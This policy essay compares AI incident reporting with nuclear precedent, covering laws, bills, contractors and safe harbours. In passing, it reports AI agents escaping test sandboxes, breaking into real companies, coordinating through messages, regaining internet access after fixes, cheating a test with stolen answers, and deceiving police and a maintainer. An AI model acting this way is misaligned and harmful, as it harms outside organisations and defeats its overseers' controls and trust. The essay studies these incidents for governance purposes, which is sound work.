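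Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told the magazine that existing channels for reporting software flaws don't suit AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have. He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. The alliance was still asking for comments on a draft, so nobody can yet tell whether competing companies would send it their worst cases.

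### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The forum says its legal arrangements keep the exchange within this law, but describes them only in general terms.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to coordinate on safety and slow the pace of improvement, and asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation. According to Fladgate, he was concerned that coordination could entrench the few companies already in the lead.

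Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have since faced a lawsuit alleging that they agreed to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, describes the lawsuit and suggests that a sentence in the accord of 29 September might protect the companies by working as the waiver Amodei wanted. Under that sentence, the companies are to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety.

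That would be weak protection, because the accord is voluntary and a president's endorsement does not by itself take away anyone's right to sue. Congress can give firmer protection, and it did so for a related activity in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. The act has an expiry date, which Congress has already had to extend. The act might cover the methods an agent used to break into a server, but it would be a poor fit for an account of how the model reasoned or how the developer trained it.

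Antitrust law is a poor excuse for silence about an incident. The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, and a warning that a test machine was connected to the internet reveals nothing about prices or release dates. The legal risk rises when developers have to fix a problem together, for example by agreeing to stop a kind of training until they understand why it made agents deceptive.

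Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models before release. This would make it much harder to hide a fault from rivals, but it would also show them unreleased products, the sort of exchange antitrust lawyers worry about.

### One contractor and four developers

The closest AI counterpart to an unshared precursor involves Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic's three break-ins happened during Irregular's tests, and models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real organisations' systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed that the breaches all four companies disclosed were part of the same issue.

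*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, describes a test in which the model played an accomplice to a malicious employee at a made-up company. Irregular's engineers had checked that the company's name was not in use, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. The test machines were also connected to the internet by mistake, and in a small fraction of runs, models attacked the real site. Several developers' models took the same test, so more than one of them probably targeted the organisation behind the site.

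Irregular calls this a single test scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one of them, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company. All three involved an unintended internet connection and a prompt that wrongly ruled one out. OpenAI (2026) reports the same combination in its case. Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes Irregular describing the Meta incident as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

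The Hugging Face breach and the UK AI Security Institute's case had different causes, but an incident at one developer can still contribute to an incident at another. During the British test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left publicly visible on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The known dates for the Irregular cases are:

| Developer | Break-ins | Developer learned | Public learned |
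|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | – | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | – | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

The warning reached the other developers quickly. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about its own case and related incidents at other developers. Irregular says that it told all the developers concerned in late July and resolved the problem before Anthropic's announcement. Irregular could switch off its own test, whereas the designers of the RBMK needed others to agree before anyone changed the rods.

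The first break-in by an Anthropic model was in April, before Gemini's in May, so a prompt warning might have spared the companies that Gemini entered. But no published account shows that anyone at Irregular or the developers knew of the problem before 23 July. On that evidence, competition did not prevent a warning in April, because nobody had yet found the break-in in the logs. This conclusion rests on statements by the companies involved, which have an interest in it.

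The incidents were hard to find in the logs. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Attacks are also normal in a hacking test, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour flags most of what the model is supposed to do. Irregular was well placed to spot a pattern because it could see runs from several developers, much as pooled reports help nuclear plants find rare precursors to accidents. But its customers usually wanted results within 48 to 72 hours, which left little time to read the logs.

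### What Google and Irregular kept to themselves

Google had known about the break-ins for about seven weeks when it confirmed them in September. Origo's *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped as soon as it recognised its mistake, the company said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google told the three companies and the American authorities. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, stressed in Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* that the model had stopped in all three cases.

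If developers published only incidents that caused damage, most near misses would go unreported. If Gemini did stop each time, the case was also worth comparing with Anthropic's, where one model carried on after recognising a real company. Developers would like to know why the models behaved differently, but Google's account gave few details. Google did not name the model, saying only that it was not the latest.

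The silence probably did little harm to safety, because Irregular had closed the connection and Anthropic had already explained the fault in its post and urged other developers to check their own tests. It did more harm to the public, which for seven weeks had an incomplete picture of how many developers were affected.

Irregular helped keep the public record incomplete. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company would not say whether other clients had experienced the problem. By its own account, it had already told Google. It later said it had timed its report to follow its customers' public comments, out of respect for their processes.

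A contractor has good reason to be this discreet, because developers would not hire one that announced their failures. But the arrangement meant that the public account could come out only as fast as the slowest customer allowed. Irregular now recommends agreeing in advance on a framework for sharing evidence such as model transcripts. A contract could go further and let a tester publish the cause of an incident, without naming the customer, after a fixed number of days.

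### A state monopoly and rival companies

Commercial rivalry is neither necessary for silence nor enough to ensure it. The Soviet state owned every RBMK, and no plant could lose customers to another, yet the ministry that ran the Leningrad plant kept its findings from the ministry that ran Chernobyl. In 2026, four competing companies learned of a common fault within days of its discovery.

However, the circumstances of the AI case favoured sharing. Anthropic was about to publish, so the other developers would soon have heard anyway, and the contractor had to deal with all of its customers. A developer that finds a fault in its own training methods has no such go-between, and its rivals may never know to ask about the fault.

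Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and arms control. Researchers repeatedly point out that private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. They also note that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that AI changes faster. Hatz argues that the nuclear record can still provide concepts and warnings, even where its institutions would not work for AI.

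Some people have proposed a government-led AI project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. Such a project would remove commercial rivalry, but the Soviet record gives no reason to expect that it would be more open about its failures. Government bodies can protect their reputations as jealously as companies do, and a state can punish people who talk.

Hatz also cites research recommending that developers decide beforehand which events count as reportable. This applies to state ministries as well as companies, since both have reasons to classify an event as less serious after it happens.

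After Chernobyl, the Soviet government could impose new rules on every RBMK in the country within six weeks. No authority can do that for every AI developer, because they work under different governments. But competing companies in an open society can make their accidents public, which Soviet engineers and plant directors could not do after accidents such as the one at Leningrad. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach led to the search that exposed the Irregular fault.

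Complicated lessons are also harder to share. According to Hatz, Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Irregular's warning was simple enough for rivals to share, since any developer could check whether its test machines were online. Explaining why a model kept looking for a way out could mean describing how its developer trained it, which is what competitors would most like to know.

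## Reports to governments: what the law requires and who may read them

Unlike a trade body or contractor, a government can require every developer to report incidents. It also decides who else may read the reports. After the Leningrad accident, one Soviet ministry withheld the findings from another that was about to start up a reactor of the same kind. Other developers therefore need the government to share reports as well as require them.

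By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on reporting AI incidents, and the US government had begun to ask for reports without such a law. GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments handle AI, published a policy brief on 18 September called *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It describes the shortcomings of the American and European rules and proposes changes.

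### What the laws cover

The three American states have all enacted laws on the most capable AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, these laws define a critical safety incident identically. The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
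2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. New York's legislators first wrote a test with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, then replaced it with California's wording.

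Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. Companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, the act's term for the most capable ones, must report these incidents. In the table, a dash marks a missing detail.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
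|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Events covered | The four kinds above | Same as California | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
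| Near misses | Only deception of the developer | Same | Same | Not covered |
| Internal testing | Covered, except tests designed to bring out the deception | Same | Same | Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | – | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State agency | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
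| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | – | Limits on passing on some reports about internal use | Officials must protect trade secrets, but may share with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report | – | None required |

The AI Act sets firm deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for reports on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. For general-purpose models, the deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories promise a first report within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

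### The Hugging Face breach under each law

Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level, so only the deception clause could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena analyzed whether that clause covered the breach and found uncertainty at every step.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing was easier to meet, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the breach was far from anything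 that could kill 50 people.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report. According to GovAI, California officials later said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. The New York and Illinois laws use the same words, so the result there would have been the same. OpenAI's August report strengthens the case that the agents subverted its controls, because they left one another messages and got back onto the internet after staff had closed the known holes. The report does not settle whether the agents deceived anyone or how close they came to causing a catastrophe.

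Arnold and Llerena object to these conditions because an official would need a report to judge whether a model had deceived its developer or become more dangerous, but the law requires a report only after the developer has reached that conclusion itself.

The clause is also limited to deception of the developer. Claude's false murder tip misled the police, and Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, but neither act deceived Anthropic, so the clause would not cover them, however dangerous the model.

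It is also unclear whether the EU's rules required a report. Serious harm to property is the closest item in the act's definition, and a break-in that Hugging Face contained within days may not qualify. The act also excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and only one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The code of practice fits better because it names cybersecurity breaches. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that doesn't prove the company had to. Without the date of the notification, outsiders can't tell whether it met the code's five-day limit.

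A report under the state laws would have contained little. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether it was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether similar incidents had happened before. On the last point, OpenAI's August report described two months of warnings, which the law would not have required the company to mention.

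### When the time limits start

All the American deadlines run from the day the developer discovers an incident or decides that one has occurred. The table applies two of these deadlines to three of the 2026 incidents, as if the laws had covered them. It compares the resulting due dates with the date the developer told the affected organisation, because nobody has published dates for reports to regulators.

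| Incident | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | August | 10 September | 4 August to 3 September | 16 August to 15 September |
| Philadelphia police | 28 September | 7 October | 1 October | 13 October |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed New York's reporting deadline whichever day in August it found the access, but it might have met California's. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic would have missed New York's deadline but met California's.

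Neither limit shortens the time a developer takes to notice an incident, and neither do OpenAI's own publication targets. A law can shorten that time only by making developers look for incidents, for example by requiring them to review their logs at set intervals. The state laws address this indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans.

### What Washington asked for in October 2026

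On 4 October President Donald Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term he has told officials to use for AI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

Anthropic's visa forms became public within a week. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reports by Anadolu Agency and Axios. The statement included no penalty and no way to check compliance. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so its demand depended on companies wanting to keep the government's goodwill.

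The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process.

The next day three agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the two definitions at the centre of the document:

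- A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the arrangements for human oversight.
- A control near-miss is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

These definitions are much broader than the states'. They cover events that cause no harm and, as Hoefer notes, events that affect no one outside the company. The actions of OpenAI's agents would have met the first definition on 26 May, when they gained internet access they were not allowed to have, and again when they took over the software server. The failed escape attempt of 8 May looks like a near miss.

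The word "uninstructed" is open to interpretation. The agencies exclude cases where someone hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, because that person counts as having instructed it. Anthropic could say that the models in its three break-ins had followed orders to attack a target or that they had left the intended task, and the company that ran the test decides which description applies.

Several of the practices address what went wrong in the summer. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and should allow only approved network connections. After an incident, they should confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk. OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests two days after staff found that agents controlled the server.

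The agencies ask developers to report control incidents and near misses to specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should tell the public, "where appropriate", as early as feasible. Developers must still meet any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA.

Within a week, the government had described disclosure both as a duty and as voluntary. On 17 October Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He added that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack.

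### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would require reports the government now only requests. The bills differ most in what must be reported and which department would take charge.

| Bill | What companies would report | Deadline | Lead department |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 (Senate) | Anything that poses an acute national security risk | 72 hours | Defense |
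| AI Incident Reporting Act (House) | Models that evade oversight or resist shutdown, stolen weights, dangerous capabilities | Seven days | Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Models that resist shutdown, hide actions from monitoring or pursue unintended goals outside controlled testing; 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Homeland Security |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on 29 September. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes it as a proposal to use the Pentagon's purchasing power. It would apply to companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. These companies would have to report espionage, theft and sabotage affecting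 their models, and renew their statements at least every 90 days. The Secretary of Defense would have to tell the Armed Services committees of both chambers about an urgent notice within seven days.

Most of these provisions protect models from people. The bill would cover an agent breaking into another company's server only if the event posed an acute risk to national security, and the Hugging Face breach might not have met that test. Reports would go from the company to the Pentagon and then to two committees, and the published description includes no way to pass lessons on to other developers.

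The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to covering near misses, because even a model's attempt to evade oversight would be reportable. The bill, sponsored by Nathaniel Moran, would require the Department of Commerce to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. A company could file early and complete its account later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department could share reports with intelligence agencies and the police.

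Moran also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a Democrat, days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to preserve a model's weights and operating records, according to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*. The breach would have fallen under the bill's category of unintended goals pursued outside controlled testing, unless OpenAI successfully argued that the model was still being tested after it escaped.

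Federal law might also weaken state laws. In September Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a Senate draft that would stop states enforcing some of their laws on AI risk. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines federal incident reporting and independent audits with limits on state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong. If Congress replaced the state laws with a broader reporting duty, little would be lost, because the state laws cover so few incidents. If it blocked them and the president refused to sign anything stronger, reporting would be voluntary. Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

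At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord, saying that companies could stop being morally bound. Chris Painter, METR's president, wanted companies and the government to share more about incidents with the public, a different request from either the accord or the bills (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

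### Singapore's request and what came of it

Other governments depend on American companies to tell them about incidents within their borders. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, asked the large AI companies on 13 October for full transparency in "almost real time". The request had no legal force. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* quotes him as saying that the companies had been cooperative and that talks were continuing. A week earlier Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* that Singapore was not making access to models and information compulsory because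 a rigid requirement might lead companies to limit their cooperation. Her concern may be realistic for a small country with limited power over foreign developers, but it is a weaker argument in California, where many of them are based.

At an online meeting with 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He wanted participants to agree first on common categories and on what to share, and only later to consider a larger system. His proposal included near misses, and he pointed to aviation as the model, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

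Such a pilot would start from a low base. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

In the United States, the follow-up has been mainly technical. In November NIST published the results of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, who pointed to weaknesses in monitoring and in preserving evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. They may have only the logs to work from.

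MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part for unintended actions, and to set up a group to exchange lessons. On 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton that defences were not keeping pace with AI-enabled threats and asked for security standards for agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

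The voluntary practices have also drawn criticism for leaving out victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article of 3 December by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that were training or testing agents, and none of those outside parties was doing either. The author sells security services, and the estimate of more than 80 incidents in total is his own. But his complaint is fair, because Hugging Face did more to identify the intruder than OpenAI's monitoring did.

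### When secrecy helps

Classification is stricter than the confidentiality that the state laws provide. An official may be free to explain the lesson of a confidential report to anyone who needs it, even though the report itself stays out of public view. Only people with clearance can read a classified report, and an official who passes on its contents can go to prison.

Two kinds of information are strong grounds for classifying part of an incident report. One is a flaw in widely used software that its maker has not yet fixed. It needs to stay secret only until users have installed the fix. The other is knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, which may need to stay secret forever.

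Secrecy about weapons need not stop AI developers from sharing safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic described how specialists at the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons had tested its models and helped it build a filter that recognises dangerous nuclear questions. The agency kept its weapons knowledge secret. Anthropic offered its approach to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, who needed the filter and a way to test it but not the secrets behind it.

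Most of an incident report does not resemble either case:

| Part of the report | Reason to restrict it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired software flaw | Attackers could use it | The maker at once; users when a repair exists |
| Steps towards a weapon | They would help someone build it | Cleared specialists; developers need only the safeguard |
| What the model did and how it got round controls | Sometimes trade secrets | Every developer |
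| Mistakes in the test environment | Embarrassment | Every developer and tester |
| Private data the agent read | The victims' privacy | The victims |

Almost all of the Leningrad findings belonged in the middle of this table. Nobody could have built a weapon from the knowledge that restarting a xenon-poisoned reactor with its control rods withdrawn had burst a channel, but the ministry withheld the whole file.

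The United States could repeat this without intending to. A Pentagon official runs its reporting process, the director of national intelligence heads the Force, and the NSA is one of the two main recipients of voluntary reports. These officials have the expertise to judge a hacking incident, but they work in organisations that normally withhold information unless someone decides to release it.

The NSA has a further conflict of interest, because it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in other people's software. When American agencies learn of a previously unknown flaw, an official review decides whether they tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for their own use. If an AI agent found such a flaw, its developer's report to the government could start that review. Developers therefore have a reason to tell the maker directly, as OpenAI did in July.

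The 2009 US executive order on classification offers some protection. It covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's account of its own incident would not normally qualify, and the company could still publish it. The order also forbids officials to classify anything to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. But outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have followed these rules.

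Moran's bill would protect classified information and allow its exchange with intelligence agencies, so its drafters expect classified AI reports. The voluntary practices let the developer judge when publication is appropriate. The public does not know whether any government has classified a report of an AI incident, how many reports the NSA has received, or whether Michael's process will allow warnings to reach developers whose staff have no security clearance.

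Governments can also keep information secret without classifying it. Under the 1992 ruling on INPO's reports, companies can expect the government to withhold what they volunteer if they don't normally publish it. The ruling probably covers most reports under the October practices. Some state laws also restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena warn that such information is of little use if it stays inside an agency in Illinois. They favor sharing it with federal officials and, through agreements like those the EU's AI Act allows, with allied governments.

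California may give its reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary. With so few developers, even a summary without names might reveal who was involved, so the state will be tempted to say very little. A count of incidents would not have helped another developer check whether its test machines were online.

### Near misses and the problem of overload

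GovAI makes seven recommendations for fixing these laws. The first two are to require reports of near misses and to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both are needed because nearly all the warnings before the Hugging Face breach were events inside OpenAI's own test environment. Some earlier proposals would have missed these warnings. For example, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which draws on nuclear power and aviation, proposes a compulsory system for models already in use.

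On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents controlled the software server. A broader rule with a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the breach began. With a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. A government office that received the report in time would still have needed the expertise to see its importance and a way to intervene, and no state office has the power to halt a test because of a near miss. Still, writing the report might have alerted OpenAI's leaders, who did not know how far the agents' cooperation had gone.

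The government could afford to read the reports, although critics, including the Frontier Model Forum, argue that officials would receive too many to handle. Companies had recorded tens of thousands of incidents by the autumn. If developers sent 30,000 short reports a year and a first reading of each took an hour, the government would need 20 analysts, each working 1,500 hours a year. NASA's aviation reporting system receives about 106,000 reports a year at its February 2026 rate.

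Recognising the important report is harder. Sidhu and colleagues point out that large numbers of alerts already burden the company staff who check them. More reports would not prevent a misjudgement like the one OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June, but a reader who saw similar alerts from several developers would be more likely to notice a pattern.

Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the volume of reports. A company could send a short notice of a serious event and a full report after dealing with it. It could group lesser events into periodic reports and leave out identifying details. Officials should be able to adjust the categories as they learn which events matter, because legislators can't do so quickly. These measures seem the right answer to the overload objection. The federal definition of a control near-miss would do as a starting point, but a compulsory rule would need examples,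 because "reasonably foreseeable" risk could cover nearly every failed command an agent tries.

### Investigations, evidence and cost

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU does not require. Outside review would then no longer depend on the developer's invitation and terms, as it did after the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena add that officials need their own investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every detail they will want.

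Investigations are expensive, and few people can do them. Reviewers at the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, noted a similar problem with a proposed system for testing models before release, which would bind developers only as far as the government agency had the staff and tools to run the tests. They thought that, with roughly five leading developers, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The argument for government is stronger for incidents, since an investigator needs to be independent of the developer whose mistake it is examining. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI Task Force, seems to favour a mixture. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the power to check their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs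 Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Investigators need to know whose agent was involved and have data to examine. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers, and rules on which data developers must keep. Transluce's uncertainty about the attempts on Library and Archives Canada shows the need for better tracing. The TechRadar article argues that the organisation whose system an agent enters should also keep its own records, because an agent can tamper with records it can reach. Better tracing would help victims most, because they could ask the right company for an explanation.

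Keeping data is expensive when a single review can involve 50 petabytes, and logs may contain users' private conversations. A sensible minimum would be to keep the logs of tests in which agents have few restrictions, because such tests produced most of the year's worst incidents and seldom involve real users. If a developer deletes these logs before anyone has reviewed them, the record of an incident can be lost permanently.

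### Safe harbour and self-incrimination

A safe harbour would protect companies from some legal consequences if they reported promptly and fully. GovAI recommends a trial. The case for one has grown stronger since GovAI's brief appeared. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that the task force plans to work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on enforcement. AI developers would then have the same reason not to report as the American pilots who would not report to the FAA.

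A new bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. If it passes, a near-miss report could help prove a crime as well as a civil claim. Under American law, a company can't withhold documents because they incriminate it, but individual employees can refuse to testify against themselves. Their lawyers may advise the engineers who understand an incident best to say nothing.

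There is a good argument against shielding companies from all liability for incidents they report. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the other duties. A company that could avoid all consequences by reporting an incident would have less reason to prevent it. Victims would also be worse off if they lost their right to sue.

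A narrow protection would avoid most of these problems. The law could bar officials and plaintiffs from using a near-miss report as evidence, but let them prove the same facts from other records. The protection would not apply if someone had been harmed, if the company had acted deliberately or if it reported late. The FAA waives penalties on similar conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The penalties matter as much as the safe harbours, because without them a company could gain protection by filing a report as misleading as the one Cruise filed about its accident in San Francisco.

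A trial of the safe harbour is a reasonable way to start, since nobody knows how much the fear of lawsuits suppresses reports. A sharp rise in near-miss reports when the protection began, as happened in aviation, would help show this. But pilots reported to NASA rather than to their regulator. If the Force's process sent reports to both engineers and prosecutors, a safe harbour might not persuade anyone to use it.

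### Who makes sure the fault is repaired

GovAI's last recommendation is that developers should make plans to fix failures, someone should check that they carry them out, and the whole industry should receive the lessons. It gets less attention than safe harbours, but the Soviet record suggests it deserves more, since nobody had the job of checking whether the designers had changed the RBMK's control rods.

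No American state law gives an agency the job of questioning other developers after an AI incident. The nearest model is the nuclear regulator's bulletin, to which plants generally have to reply. After Anthropic's July disclosure, an agency with a similar power could have asked every developer whether its test machines could reach the internet and when it had last checked. Companies could have answered without revealing how they train their models.

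The objection about cost is weakest here, because sending a question to a handful of companies costs little. The difficulty is legal authority, since a company could ignore a government office's question unless the law required a reply, and the office would need permission to describe one company's incident to its competitors. Irregular warned several developers within days because all of them were its customers. A government office that received every developer's reports could do the same for the whole industry if its confidentiality rules allowed it.
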